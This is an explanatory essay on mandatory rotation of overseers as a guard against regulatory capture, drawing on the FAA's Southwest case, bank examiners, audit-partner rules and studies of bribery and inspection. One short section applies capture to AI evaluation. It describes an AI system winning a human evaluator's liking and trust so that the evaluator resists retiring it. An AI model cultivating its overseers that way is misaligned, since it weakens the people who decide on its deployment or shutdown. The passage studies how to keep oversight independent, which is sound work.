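# Mandatory rotation of overseers as a defence against capture

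## What rotation is and what it is meant to prevent

Rotation is a compulsory change of the person or organisation assigned to oversee a particular party. Governments and regulators require it of some auditors and bank examiners, and foreign ministries move their diplomats from post to post. They usually do this because they fear that someone who deals with the same people for years will come to take their side.

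A case at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US air safety regulator, shows the kind of conduct that rotation is meant to prevent. A principal maintenance inspector there supervised the inspectors who checked the upkeep of Southwest Airlines' aircraft. On 15 March 2007 Southwest told him that it had missed mandatory checks for fuselage cracks on some of its Boeing 737s. FAA rules required him to ensure that those aircraft were grounded. Instead, he let them keep flying and encouraged the airline to report the lapse through a voluntary disclosure programme, which would spare it any penalty. *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines and Use of Regulatory Partnership* (2008), by the US Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, found that 46 aircraft made 1,451 flights over the next eight days, carrying an estimated 145,000 passengers.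 When Southwest inspected the aircraft, it found cracks in five.

Inspectors in the FAA office had complained since 2003 that their supervisor obstructed enforcement against Southwest, according to the Independent Review Team (2008), a panel that reviewed the FAA's safety oversight for the Secretary of Transportation. One inspector who had reported to him joined Southwest two weeks after leaving the FAA and ran the airline's disclosure programme. The DOT Office of Inspector General concluded that the FAA office had developed an "overly collaborative relationship" with Southwest and recommended that the FAA periodically rotate its supervisory inspectors, which the FAA declined to do.

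The case is weaker evidence against long tenure than it looks. The Inspector General traced the breakdown to missing management controls, chiefly the lack of anything to stop one inspector from accepting and closing a disclosure alone. The supervisor explained that grounding the aircraft would have hurt the FAA politically, which sounds more like loyalty to his employer than fondness for an airline. One of the two inspectors who exposed him had also watched Southwest for years without becoming lenient, and had been raising concerns about its compliance since 2003.

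### Capture and the routes to it

Rotation is meant to guard against capture. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has examined capture at several bank regulators. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2020) defines regulatory capture as a condition in which a regulator serves private interests, such as those of the industry it regulates, at the expense of the public interest "due to actions taken by the interested parties".

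That last clause is too narrow for a rotation rule. An overseer can come to favour the overseen party without anyone trying to bring that about, and Southwest's managers told the Independent Review Team that they had been largely unaware of the quarrel inside the FAA office. The summary of GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019) omits the clause and describes a regulator acting in the industry's interest rather than the public's. An overseer is captured when they serve the overseen party's interests at the expense of those the oversight is for, however this came about and even if they are sincere.

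People get there by different routes, and a change of person does not close all of them.

Most rotation rules aim to prevent capture through familiarity, meaning the trust, liking and shared outlook that grow with repeated dealings, as distinct from money or career interest. GAO notes that a large bank can put pressure on the examiners embedded in it through the social ties they form there. A bank can also make confrontation unpleasant and cooperation socially or intellectually rewarding, until examiners avoid confrontations they ought to have. A new examiner arrives without the ties, but the bank can still make confrontation unpleasant for them.

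Overseers can also be reluctant to reverse their own earlier judgments, even if they feel no warmth towards the people they oversee. In *Actions Needed To Strengthen FAA's Safety Oversight and Use of Partnership Programs*, his testimony to Congress as Inspector General, Scovel (2008) counted eight Southwest violations of four safety directives between December 2006 and March 2008. The FAA accepted five of them into the disclosure programme. Each acceptance required a fix that would prevent a recurrence, so an inspector who rejected the next disclosure as a repeat would have been conceding that he had approved a fix that failed. A newcomer, who did not make or accept the earlier judgments, has no such record to defend and can find errors as a result. Auditors call this benefit a fresh look. Rotation does more against this reluctance than against any other route to capture, although a successor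 from the same office may still hesitate to embarrass a colleague.

Rotation is less effective against capture that works through the hope of a job or fees. GAO argues that rotation limits what a bank gains by winning over any one examiner, since the favour lasts only until the examiner moves on. This is partly right, but an examiner may hope to work somewhere in the industry rather than at a particular company, and that hope will continue into the next assignment. GAO cites a study of US patent examiners in which Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that clients of law firms in the regions where examiners later went to work received lower-quality patents.

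Rotating individual auditors or examiners does not remove the pressure that comes from fees. The client pays the accounting firm, so a new auditor from the same firm still depends on the same client's money. *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, a statement from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, lists pressure over audit fees among the things that can distract an auditor from signs of fraud. Some US bank regulators also charge for examinations, which lets a bank threaten to change its charter and pay its fees to another regulator.

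The remaining route to capture is dependence on the overseen party for information. The Independent Review Team reported that airlines and regulators agreed almost unanimously that most of the information behind current safety improvements would never surface if airlines did not volunteer it. An overseer who relies on volunteered information has a reason to stay on good terms with the party providing it. A successor is even more dependent, because they know less about where to look without help.

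Later events at Southwest fit this division. The FAA transferred the supervisor to another office. In February 2020 the Inspector General reported that the FAA had not effectively overseen Southwest's systems for managing safety risks, and the FAA agreed with the findings. AVweb's *FAA Admits Lax Oversight Of Southwest Airlines* reports that investigators substantiated several allegations, including that FAA inspectors found dealing with the airline intimidating and that senior FAA leaders had interfered at the local oversight office between 2018 and 2020. One episode at one airline cannot show how often this happens, but a tenure limit on local supervisors would not have addressed either the intimidation or the interference.

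Rotation also would not have changed the FAA's idea of whom it worked for. Since 2003 the agency had defined its "customers" as the people and companies that asked it for certification and other services. At *Critical Lapses in Federal Aviation Administration Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008), a House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure hearing on the Southwest case, the chairman, James Oberstar, objected that the agency's only customer was the travelling public. If an agency teaches every inspector to see the airline as the customer, an inspector's successor will see it that way too. GAO has made a related complaint, that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises the largest US banks, judged its risk of capture only by the tone of its press coverage and how far its examiners rotated.

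### The parts of a rotation rule

At the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another US bank supervisor, the examiner-in-charge, who leads the examination of a large bank, serves for five years and then stays away from that bank for at least 24 months. This rule defines who is covered, the tenure cap (the longest time an overseer may stay with one overseen party) and the cooling-off period (the time that must pass before the overseer may return). A complete rule must also cover who picks the successor and what exceptions are allowed.

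The cost of rotation depends largely on which staff it covers. When the FAA rejected rotation, it estimated that moving staff every three years would cost $12 million a year if the rule covered only principal inspectors, $27 million if it also covered managers, and $129.3 million if it covered all flight inspectors. Narrower coverage is cheaper but can leave out important staff. GAO has faulted the FDIC for excluding the case managers of large banks, who also play a key part in examinations.

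A tenure cap can count years or rounds of work. For small banks, the FDIC counts examinations, and nobody may lead more than two in a row at the same bank. The length of the cap matters. Complaints about the Southwest supervisor began in 2003, and he mishandled the disclosure about four years later. A three-year cap would probably have moved him by then, but a five-year cap might well have left him in place.

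A cooling-off period can be the time before an overseer who has rotated off may return, which prevents two friendly overseers from simply alternating. The term also refers to the time that must pass before a person may move between overseer and overseen. After the Southwest case, the FAA agreed to start a rulemaking for a two-year period in which a former inspector hired by an airline he or she had inspected could not represent it to the agency. This second kind is meant to reduce the influence of a hoped-for job on an overseer, which a tenure cap mostly doesn't address.

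If the overseen party has a say in choosing the successor, rotation gives it regular chances to replace a strict overseer with a mild one. Two FAA cases show that the danger is real. After one of the Southwest whistleblowers spoke up, the FAA received an anonymous complaint, and the office manager said the supervisor had indicated that it came from a Southwest representative. Nobody substantiated the complaint, yet the FAA took the whistleblower off his oversight duties for five months. At Northwest Airlines, FAA managers moved an inspector who had reported safety concerns to office work after the airline complained. With a fixed term, rather than moves at a manager's discretion, the overseen party cannot bring the date forward by complaining, though it knows the date and can wait for the overseer to leave.

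Some overseers will always have a good reason to be exempted from rotation, such as an unfinished investigation, a rare skill or a family that cannot relocate. The FAA's first objection to rotation, ahead of cost, was that regular moves were impractical for inspectors and their families. If local managers can grant exemptions on their own, they will tend to keep exactly the overseers everyone is comfortable with, so it matters who approves exemptions and whether anyone outside the office sees the list.

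### What acquaintance is worth

An overseer who gets to know the party they oversee may become biased, but also learns where to look for hidden problems, which records are unreliable and which explanations the party has given before. A rotation rule discards this knowledge along with the bias, which is the central trade-off in the subject.

*The Effects of Auditor Tenure on Fraud and Its Detection* discusses the worry that auditors grow "too cozy" with a company, but in its formal model, keeping the same auditor leaves less fraud undetected over two periods than changing auditors does. In an empirical study, *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, Gipper reported no average decline in audit quality as partners stayed on, and little sign that their replacements brought a fresh look.

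The Independent Review Team faced the same choice at the FAA, and accepted both that long relationships raise the risk of capture and that detailed knowledge of one airline is valuable. It rejected compulsory rotation, which it thought would serve no positive purpose in most cases. Instead, it proposed sending reviewers to any office whose managers had stayed together for more than three years, and the reviewers could recommend breaking up the management team. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *U.S. Secretary of Transportation Mary E. Peters Announces New Steps to Improve* (2008) lists the proposal as accepted.

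A review of this kind preserves expertise in every office that turns out not to be captured. But it depends on someone recognising capture, and the FAA did this poorly at Southwest. From September 2005 the agency ordered one internal review there and received requests for two more. Regional managers intervened in early 2006, and an evaluation team visited that June. The agency treated the problem as a personality clash and recommended team-building. The panel proposed using experienced managers from other regions, which should help, but a fixed term works even when the diagnosis is wrong.

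### The overseers in question

An audit partner is the person in an accounting firm who leads a client's audit and signs for it. Replacing the partner puts a new person in charge, but the firm stays on and keeps its files and fee. US law has required a new partner every five years since 2002.

The audit firm to which the partner belongs can stay with a client for decades. KPMG had audited Silicon Valley Bank since 1994 when the bank collapsed in 2023, and CFO Dive reported that the length of the relationship revived an old argument about limiting how long a firm can audit the same client. Replacing the firm removes the partner's colleagues and the firm's financial interest in keeping the client, but also most of the knowledge built up over the years.

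Bank examiners judge whether a bank is safe and sound. In the United States they visit small banks periodically and examine large ones continuously, so examiners at a large bank may spend more time with the bank's staff than with their own agency's.

Diplomats are overseers only in a loose sense, since they report on a host government and argue their own government's case to it but don't supervise anyone. Some drift towards arguing the host country's case back home, which the profession calls clientitis. Foreign ministries move diplomats every few years partly to prevent this, and lose language skills and contacts with each move.

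In artificial intelligence, both the company and the AI system itself could capture an overseer. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access close to that of its staff, is in much the same position as a resident bank examiner, and the company could capture the evaluator by any of the routes described above. The AI system cannot offer the evaluator a job, as its developer may, but a person who converses with a system for weeks may come to like it, trust its accounts of itself, or resist evidence against an earlier favourable verdict.

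These two kinds of capture can bias an evaluator for or against the company. An evaluator close to the company might approve a release too readily, while one attached to a system might oppose the company's decision to retire it. They also require different kinds of rotation. Moving an evaluator to another company cuts ties with the first company's staff, whereas cutting the tie with a system only requires moving the evaluator to a different system, possibly at the same company.

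With AI systems, it also matters whether the person is a handler, who converses or works with a system under review, or a decider, who rules on whether the system is deployed, restricted or shut down. Handlers need to know the system well enough to notice when it behaves unlike itself, whereas deciders can work from records and need never talk to it. When one person does both jobs, any attachment to the system directly affects the ruling, much as the Southwest supervisor could accept and close a disclosure without his manager learning how serious it was. The Inspector General's first recommendation in that case was to require a second signature. Separating the jobs would let a handler stay long enough to be useful, but it leaves the decider reliant on what the handler chooses to report.

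## Finding out whether long acquaintance is the problem

Suppose an inspector has visited the same factory for six years and now reports half as many violations as she did at the start. She may have grown fond of the manager, be trading leniency for favours, be defending what she passed last year, or have become less strict at every factory she visits. The factory may also have become safer. Rotation helps with only some of these causes, so rule-makers should first find out which one applies.

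### Favours that depend on meeting again

An overseer and a company can collude without liking each other, as long as each expects to deal with the other again. Economists call this a repeated game. When the overseer overlooks a violation, she takes a risk immediately and has to hide what she did. The company rewards her later, and the rewards stop if she ever refuses. She keeps overlooking violations only while the future rewards she expects outweigh the risk and effort.

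Take a favour that costs her 3, in an arrangement that brings her 2, after costs, in each later period. The pairing continues from one period to the next with probability 0.8. She therefore has a 0.8 chance of collecting the next period's 2, a 0.64 chance of collecting the 2 after that, and so on. The future is worth

2 × (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + …) = 2 × 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = 8.

Since 8 is more than 3, collusion holds. If her agency sends her to a different company every period, her future with this company is worth 0 and she has no reason to do the favour.

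A little more turnover may achieve nothing, however. If the probability of continuing drops from 0.8 to 0.7, the future is still worth about 4.7. Collusion fails only when the probability falls below 0.6, where the future is worth exactly 3. Nobody knows these numbers for a real inspector, so we can't use them to set a rotation interval, but the example suggests why a mild rule could leave a corrupt arrangement intact.

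A known end date also weakens collusion. In the final period the company has no reason to reward the overseer, because she will never rule on its affairs again. She can foresee this, so she has no reason to do it a favour in the period before. Both sides can apply the same reasoning to every earlier period, so neither has a reason to start colluding. This reasoning fails if the end date is uncertain, since there is always some chance of another period, or if the company can pay her after she leaves, for example with a job.

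This helps to distinguish traded favours from familiarity. Traded favours should stop as a fixed term runs out, whereas an overseer who has come to like the company has no reason to stop liking it in her final year. But the last year is hard to interpret, because people also work less hard when they are about to leave. Winn's *Partner Rotation and PCAOB Inspections* found, in an experiment, that experienced professional auditors put in less effort in the year before a compulsory change of partner. A high risk of inspection by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US audit regulator, offset some of the decline.

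Abbink (1999), in *Staff Rotation*, tested the repeated-game account after the German federal government ordered regular rotation in posts exposed to corruption. In each round of his game, a firm could offer an official a bribe of up to 9 talers, the experiment's currency. If she accepted, she received three times the amount, and both players ran a 0.3% risk of being disqualified and losing everything they had earned. She then chose between an honest decision, which paid each of them 36 talers, and a manipulated one, which paid the firm 56 and her only 30. The manipulated decision also took 3 talers from each of the 16 other people in the session. The instructions used neutral language and never mentioned bribery.

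In 18 pairs that stayed together for 30 rounds, firms offered 2.93 talers on average, and officials chose the manipulated decision 43.3% of the time. When Abbink reshuffled the pairs at random every round, the average offer fell to 1.65 talers and manipulated decisions fell to 14.3%. (The fixed pairs came from an earlier experiment that he had run with two colleagues, using the same game and software.)

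Reshuffling the pairs changed how both officials and firms behaved. Officials who received an offer were less likely to return the favour to a stranger. Firms offered 3.43 talers more after a manipulated decision than after an honest one when the pairs were fixed, but only 1.20 talers more when they were reshuffled. The larger difference in fixed pairs is how firms rewarded officials they would meet again.

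The players sat behind curtains and never learned who their partners were, so friendship can't explain much of the result. Repeated exchange was enough to sustain bribery, and breaking it up removed most of the damage. An agency that suspects bribery therefore has a reason to rotate its staff even if they aren't friendly with the companies they oversee.

The results fit the theory less well in two ways. Everyone knew the game would last 30 rounds, so by the backward argument there should have been no bribery, yet the fixed pairs manipulated over two-fifths of their decisions. Some bribery also survived among strangers, who had almost nothing to gain from each other in future. A known end date is probably a weaker safeguard than the theory implies, and rotation won't stop people who feel obliged to repay a bribe from someone they may never meet again.

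Later experiments agree on how rotation affects officials but not on how it affects firms. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, studied officials who had committed themselves to reciprocating bribes. Rotation did not change the share of firms offering bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer harmful decisions. Bühren (2020) ran bribery games for *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*. Officials in both countries returned fewer favours to strangers. German firms anticipated this by bribing less often and offering less, but Chinese firms reacted differently. If firms keep offering bribes, an agency that counts attempts could wrongly conclude that rotation has failed.

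All these games reshuffled partners far more often than any agency could. They also left out the cost of training newcomers, which Abbink acknowledges must be weighed against the gain.

### Rotating auditors in the laboratory

Unlike a player in a bribery game, an auditor has to work out what is true, and knowing the client may help. Two laboratory experiments tested rotation in this setting.

*An Experimental Investigation of Retention and Rotation Requirements* (Dopuch, King and Schwartz, 2001) compared four sets of rules, which required managers to keep their auditor for a time, to change auditors, to do one and then the other, or to do neither. Participants playing auditors were less willing to bias their reports towards management when the rules required rotation. When the rules did not, many managers chose to keep the same auditor for several periods, and those auditors reported more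 favourably.

The long pairings also had a benefit, because managers in them invested more. Rotation made the reports more independent but reduced the confidence behind that investment. It is hard to say how much of the bias came from time spent together, because managers chose which auditors to keep, and an auditor who hopes to be kept has a reason to please the manager from the start.

Bowlin, Hobson and Piercey (2015), in *The Effects of Auditor Rotation, Professional Skepticism, and Interactions with Managers*, found that rotation could make auditors more trusting. Participants played in anonymous pairs over a computer network. The manager chose aggressive or conservative financial reporting and could make true or false claims about it. The auditor decided whether to believe the claims and chose a cheap or an expensive audit. A cheap audit was the auditor's best choice if the manager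 had reported conservatively and the worst if the manager had reported aggressively. Aggressive reporting gave the manager the best result if the auditor chose the cheap audit and the worst if the auditor chose the expensive one.

The effect of rotation depended on how the auditors framed their task. Some assessed how likely the manager's claims were to be true, and others how likely they were to be false, which is logically the same question. Among auditors looking for truth, those who stayed with one manager became too trusting, and rotation reduced the problem, but among auditors looking for falsehood, those who rotated were too trusting.

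*Surprising Effects of Mandatory Auditor Rotation on Audit Quality*, the three researchers' own account of the study, attributes this to confidence. Auditors who know a manager can more easily think of reasons for whichever possibility they are considering, whether it is that the manager is honest or that the manager is lying. A newcomer has less information to draw on in either case.

If this holds in real oversight, rotation would suit work in which people confirm that a company complies, but could harm work in which they hunt for fraud or hidden hazards. The researchers suggest that teaching auditors to look for falsehood may be cheaper than rotating them. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. INCP's *Auditor rotation may actually inhibit skepticism* gives the sample as 226 US college students, and suspicion that lasts through an experiment may not last through years of friendly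 meetings. The journal also published a one-page correction in 2024, which is worth checking before relying on the exact figures.

A warm relationship by itself is therefore poor evidence of capture. Accounting Today's *Study questions value of auditor rotation* describes a survey of 233 pairs of auditors and their contacts at client firms, which found that trust and professional scepticism could coexist. Participants reported their own attitudes, so the survey provides little evidence of how well anyone audited.

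### Repeat visits in the field

Two large studies used inspection records, which cover real relationships, to compare first visits with return visits. The studies also separated an overseer's history with one site from their overall experience of the job. This distinction matters because an overseer who has grown lenient with age will still be lenient after moving to another site.

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. One large auditing firm carried out the audits for companies that bought the suppliers' goods. The researchers compared each supplier with itself over time, which removes fixed differences between good and bad factories. The firm assigned auditors mainly by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader, so it probably did not deliberately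 send returning auditors to the better factories.

Teams that included someone who had audited the supplier before reported 4% fewer violations, or about 6.2 compared with an average of 6.5. Teams with longer service at the auditing firm reported more violations, although each extra year added less. The leniency was therefore associated with returning to the same factory, and replacing veterans with beginners would have made the audits worse. Short and colleagues note that studies of government inspectors have found experienced inspectors to be less strict, so an agency can't assume that its own staff follow either pattern.

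A 4% difference is small, and an agency looking at raw counts could easily confuse it with the improvement that follows a first audit. Auditors found nearly one violation fewer at a supplier's second audit than at its first, whoever carried it out, presumably because factories fixed what the first audit had exposed. That drop is about three times the effect of a returning auditor. If an agency saw counts fall at sites with long-serving inspectors and blamed familiarity for all of the fall, it would be punishing its inspectors largely for improvements their own work had prompted.

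Short and colleagues could not tell why returning auditors reported fewer violations. The auditors might have grown friendly with managers, taken bribes, or kept looking where they had looked before. They might also have been better at persuading the factory to fix problems, in which case some of the violations missing from their reports no longer existed.

*Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) avoided part of this problem by using later product recalls as the outcome. It studied US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) investigators who inspected medical-device plants. According to Today's Medical Developments, Ball's reason for using recalls was that they are hard to manipulate, whereas fewer violations may mean better conditions.

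The study covered 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls at 2,244 plants over seven years. Compared with an investigator's first visit to a plant, the risk of a recall at any given time was 21% higher after the same person's second visit and 57% higher after the third. Inspection results also predicted future recalls less accurately as the investigator's history with the plant grew. The figure for third visits calls for some caution because the data include only 171 of them.

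The online appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* makes it fairly clear that experience of the particular plant produced the result. Experience at other plants had almost no relation to recalls. The pattern also held when the researchers compared each investigator with themselves, so it isn't merely the result of careless investigators making more return visits. The FDA didn't seem to be sending investigators back to plants with a worse record. Investigators did return more often to plants whose products needed the stricter kind of approval, but the analysis allowed for that.

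The order of visits mattered even more. Of the 1,570 return visits, 1,147 were by the investigator who had also made the previous inspection, and these visits accounted for the added risk. When somebody else had inspected the plant in between, a returning investigator's history there was associated with a roughly 40% lower risk of recall. This estimate rests on only 423 visits, but it suggests that investigators can use what they know about a plant without becoming complacent if a colleague inspects it between their visits. This supports a cooling-off period over a permanent ban on return.

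Investigators who came back to a plant after a gap did not prompt more recalls. This also helps to answer the objection that investigators who know a plant well prompt more recalls because they find more faults, since the returning investigators knew the plant too.

The study gives less support to the idea that investigators became more lenient, since they were no less likely to give the harshest verdict at plants they had visited before. They may have applied the same standards but missed new problems, or plant managers may have learned what each investigator looked at and relaxed about the rest. In *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), a press release from INFORMS, which published the study, Siemsen suggested that increased familiarity may let the plant relax its standards. Sending a different investigator would help in each of these cases,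 so the agency can act without knowing which explanation is right.

According to INFORMS, rotating investigators would prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20%, for an extra $800,000 in travel. That would be excellent value, but the estimate is a projection from past records, not a trial result. It assumes that acquaintance caused the whole difference, and the only cost given is travel.

### When the problem is who pays

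In the supply-chain study, auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid for the audit than when the buyer paid, about twice the effect of a returning auditor.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when the payment changes. Plants there with high pollution potential had to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator on a two-year trial covering all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. About half of the plants, chosen at random, came under new rules:

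- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, set high enough to cover the cost of measuring pollution.
- An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings in unannounced visits, known as back-checks.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay also depended on how accurate the back-checks showed the readings to be.

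Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they would satisfy the rule without looking suspiciously good. Some auditors had probably not measured anything, since plants could buy an audit for less than it cost to take the readings. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Plants then reduced their pollution, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

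Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants with the new rules. Their skill and character were the same in both places, so the rules must have made the difference. A general loss of standards would also be hard to use as an explanation, since it would have affected their work under both systems.

Gujarat also already had a rotation rule, which barred an audit firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. Whether or not anyone enforced it, the rule had not produced honest reports in a market where plants could shop for their next auditor.

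The experiment does not prove that payment alone was to blame, because Duflo and colleagues introduced the new rules as a package and could not separate their effects experimentally. They did find some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped in the second year. Random assignment also gave many plants an auditor they would not have chosen, so it may have ended some long acquaintances as well as the plants' power to hire. But the experiment does show that reporting can be badly biased for commercial reasons and can improve quickly when those reasons change. If the overseen party chooses and pays the overseer, it makes sense to fix that before adding a tenure cap.

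### Telling the causes apart

An agency can run similar comparisons on its own records if they show who made each visit, who paid for it and whether that inspector had been there before. It also needs some measure of actual conditions, such as later accidents or unannounced second inspections at a random sample of sites.

Comparing long pairings with short ones can mislead when the people involved chose how long to stay together. Bowlin and colleagues point out that auditors tend to drop aggressive clients and that aggressive companies go through more auditors, so the pairs that last may have been better behaved from the start. Archival studies of auditor tenure have the same weakness. Changes that nobody chose are more informative, such as when an inspector falls ill and a colleague covers the visit.

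These patterns would point to each cause:

- **Familiarity:** an overseer misses or excuses more at one site with each consecutive visit but stays strict elsewhere, and a substitute at that site finds more.
- **Traded favours:** leniency goes together with gifts or other benefits, and fades as a known end date approaches.
- **Reluctance to reverse earlier judgments:** a newcomer finds mostly old problems that the predecessor had passed, although the predecessor was still reporting new ones.
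- **Who pays:** the same overseer is softer where the overseen party pays, starting with the first visit, and readings cluster just inside the legal limit.
- **General experience:** leniency grows with years in the job and appears even at sites the overseer has never visited.
- **Pressure or habits across the whole agency:** newcomers are as lenient as the people they replace, while outside checks find problems that both missed.
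- **Real improvement:** newcomers and outside checks find less wrong as well, and accidents or recalls fall.

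## Rotating the person in charge: audit partners

Accounting firms that audit US listed companies have rotated their lead partners since the 1970s. Researchers can use this record to check whether partners become less strict as they get to know a client, and whether their replacements bring a fresh look.

### What the US rules require

The accounting profession wrote the first rule itself after Congress investigated the industry in the mid-1970s. In 1978, according to Gipper, lead partners could normally serve five consecutive years, but the head of their firm could grant two more in unusual circumstances if another partner carried out an in-depth review. By 2002 the limit was seven years, after which the partner had to stay away from the client for two.

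Congress tightened the rotation requirement in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed. Section 203 bars an accounting firm from auditing a company if the lead partner, or the partner who reviews the lead partner's work, has worked on that company's audit in each of the previous five fiscal years. Because one partner who stays too long puts the firm in breach, the firm has a good reason to track how long each has served.

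The Act did not say how long a partner must then stay away. The SEC's *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence* (2003), the release that put section 203 into effect, set the period at five years for both partners. Many large accounting firms had asked for a shorter period. One commenter, Turner, objected that a partner could spend a short absence as the client's "relationship partner" and then take the audit back. The final rule requires a lead partner to leave the audit altogether for those five years. Guidance from August 2003, which PwC (2003) reproduces, also limits how long anyone else can serve as relationship partner.

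The SEC extended rotation to some other partners as well:

| Who | Longest service | Time away |
|---|---|---|
| Lead partner and reviewing partner | 5 years | 5 years |
| Other partners who make significant accounting decisions or deal regularly with management, and the lead partner at any subsidiary with at least 20% of the company's assets or revenues | 7 years | 2 years |
| Specialists, technical advisers at the firm's national office, partners at smaller subsidiaries, and staff below partner level | No limit | None |

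The SEC sorted partners into these groups by how much each one decides about the accounts and how close each one is to the client's senior managers. The lead partner ranks high on both, and a specialist usually ranks low. The same test would help anyone deciding which overseers to rotate, because it identifies people who have both the opportunity to become too friendly with those they oversee and the power to favour them.

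The SEC originally proposed that nearly every partner on an audit rotate off after five years and stay off for another five. One commenter replied that a firm would have to rotate 181 partners in 88 countries for a single multinational client. Others warned that some countries had few partners who knew US accounting rules.

The seven-year limit also lets firms prepare successors. A partner can work on a client's audit for two years, learn the business, and then lead the audit for five. A lead partner who reaches the five-year cap on leading the audit may therefore have known the same managers for seven years.

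The SEC also stopped partners from satisfying the rule by moving to another investment fund in the same group, where the managers may well be the same people. Small accounting firms, with fewer than five listed clients and fewer than ten partners, are exempt because many of them would otherwise have to give up those clients. In return, at least once every three years the PCAOB must review all of an exempt firm's audits that the rule would have covered.

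### How researchers measure an audit

An audit that misses an error looks the same as a good audit until somebody finds the error. Researchers therefore use audit-quality proxies, measurable stand-ins for how good an audit was, all of which can mislead.

A restatement corrects accounts that a company has already published. It is fairly direct evidence that the auditor missed something, but restatements only cover errors that came to light. Researchers can also date them by the year of the error or the year of the correction. Suppose a partner misses an error in the 2010 accounts, a new partner takes over in 2011, and the company announces the correction in 2012. A researcher who counts the restatement in 2010 will attribute it to the first partner. If it is counted in 2012, it may look like a sign of trouble under the second partner, or of the second partner finding what the first one missed.

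Accruals are amounts that a company records before any cash changes hands, such as an allowance for customers who won't pay. They often depend on judgment, so managers can use them to make the company's results look better. Researchers predict a company's accruals from its circumstances and treat a large gap between the predicted and actual figures as a sign of manipulation that the auditor failed to stop. But a gap can also come from fast growth, a merger or an unusual line of business.

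A study that stopped at the simplest version of Gipper's analysis would have reported a benefit from long partner tenure that probably did not exist. In that version, unusual accruals shrank as partners stayed on, which suggested that audits improved. The trend lost its statistical significance when the analysis allowed for factors such as the client's risk, growth and mergers. It was essentially zero when Gipper compared each client with itself over time and used total accruals.

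For some proxies, it is unclear even whether a higher value means better or worse auditing. An auditor who warns that a company may not survive could be showing independence or seeking protection from lawsuits. More audit adjustments (corrections the auditor obtains before the accounts are published) could mean closer checking or sloppier drafts. A late filing may mean that the auditor is resisting something doubtful, or that a new partner is still learning the business.

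Inspections measure audit quality more directly, because inspectors examine the audit work itself. The PCAOB records a finding when the auditor did not gather enough evidence to support the opinion, whether or not the accounts were wrong. But in Gipper's data, the PCAOB inspected only about 10% of each year's audits and had findings on 34% of those. It also chooses which audits to inspect, so they may not be typical.

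### The largest US study

Until 2017, US companies did not have to disclose who led their audit, so outsiders usually couldn't tell when the partner changed. The PCAOB collects the names confidentially, along with fees and hours worked, and it gave Gipper, Hail and Leuz access for their study *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, published in 2021.

The data cover 3,333 clients of the six largest US audit firms from 2008 to 2014. These clients made up 46% of the companies registered with the SEC but 85% of their combined market value. The partner changed 3,852 times, and 2,385 of these changes came at the five-year limit. Gipper and colleagues looked for a trend in quality over a partner's five years, using all the proxies described above except audit adjustments and late filings. They also used two scores that estimate how closely a company's accounts resemble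 those in known fraud cases.

The study found no decline in average audit quality as partners stayed on. For accruals, the test could have detected a change as small as 0.07% of a company's total assets per year of tenure, or $700,000 for a company with assets of $1 billion.

The evidence from inspections is less certain. In a footnote to the 2017 draft, Gipper counts only the major faults that audit firms found when they inspected their own work. The rate of these faults rose by about 0.8 percentage points with each year of tenure, compared with an average rate of 8.8%. That would be a substantial rise over five years, but it was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.09), and Gipper advises caution. The study included so few inspected audits that it could easily have missed a real decline in audit quality.

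There was also little sign that new partners brought a fresh look. Companies announced more restatements in the first two years under a new partner, which may mean that new partners helped find old errors. But they don't seem to have prevented new ones, since the accounts for those two years were just as likely as those for other years to need correcting later, and accruals did not fall.

In the first year after a compulsory rotation, audit fees fell and hours rose, but both changes reversed over the partner's term. A new partner needs time to learn the client's business. The client can also use the rotation to bargain for lower fees, and a partner who has just met the managers may find it hard to ask for more. In the draft, fees fell only in cities where audit firms competed strongly, which supports the bargaining explanation.

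This pattern makes a client more profitable for the audit firm each year. By the fifth year, the partner knows the managers best and the firm earns the most per hour of work. If familiarity and fees together were enough to corrupt the average audit, quality should have dropped in that year, but the only sign of a drop was the hint in the firms' own inspections.

A change of partner may have made so little difference partly because the lead partner does only a small share of the work, and most of the people who check the figures can stay when the partner leaves. The median lead partner spent 293 hours a year on a client, about 4.5% of the total audit hours, and the median reviewing partner spent 51 hours.

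### How firms prepare for the change

Audit firms often prepare for a rotation through shadowing, in which the incoming partner works beside the outgoing one. For large clients, this can begin up to two years before the rotation, according to anecdotal accounts that Gipper cites.

The evidence for these handovers is indirect and comes from the hours that partners recorded. At larger clients, the combined hours of all the partners on the audit rose in the outgoing partner's final year, and new lead partners then needed no significant extra time in their first year. At smaller clients, hours did not rise before the rotation, and the new partner worked extra hours afterwards. Someone therefore seems to have been learning the job in advance at the larger clients. However, the findings for before and after the rotation come from different periods, because the PCAOB changed how it collected partner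 hours in 2012, so the link between them is an inference.

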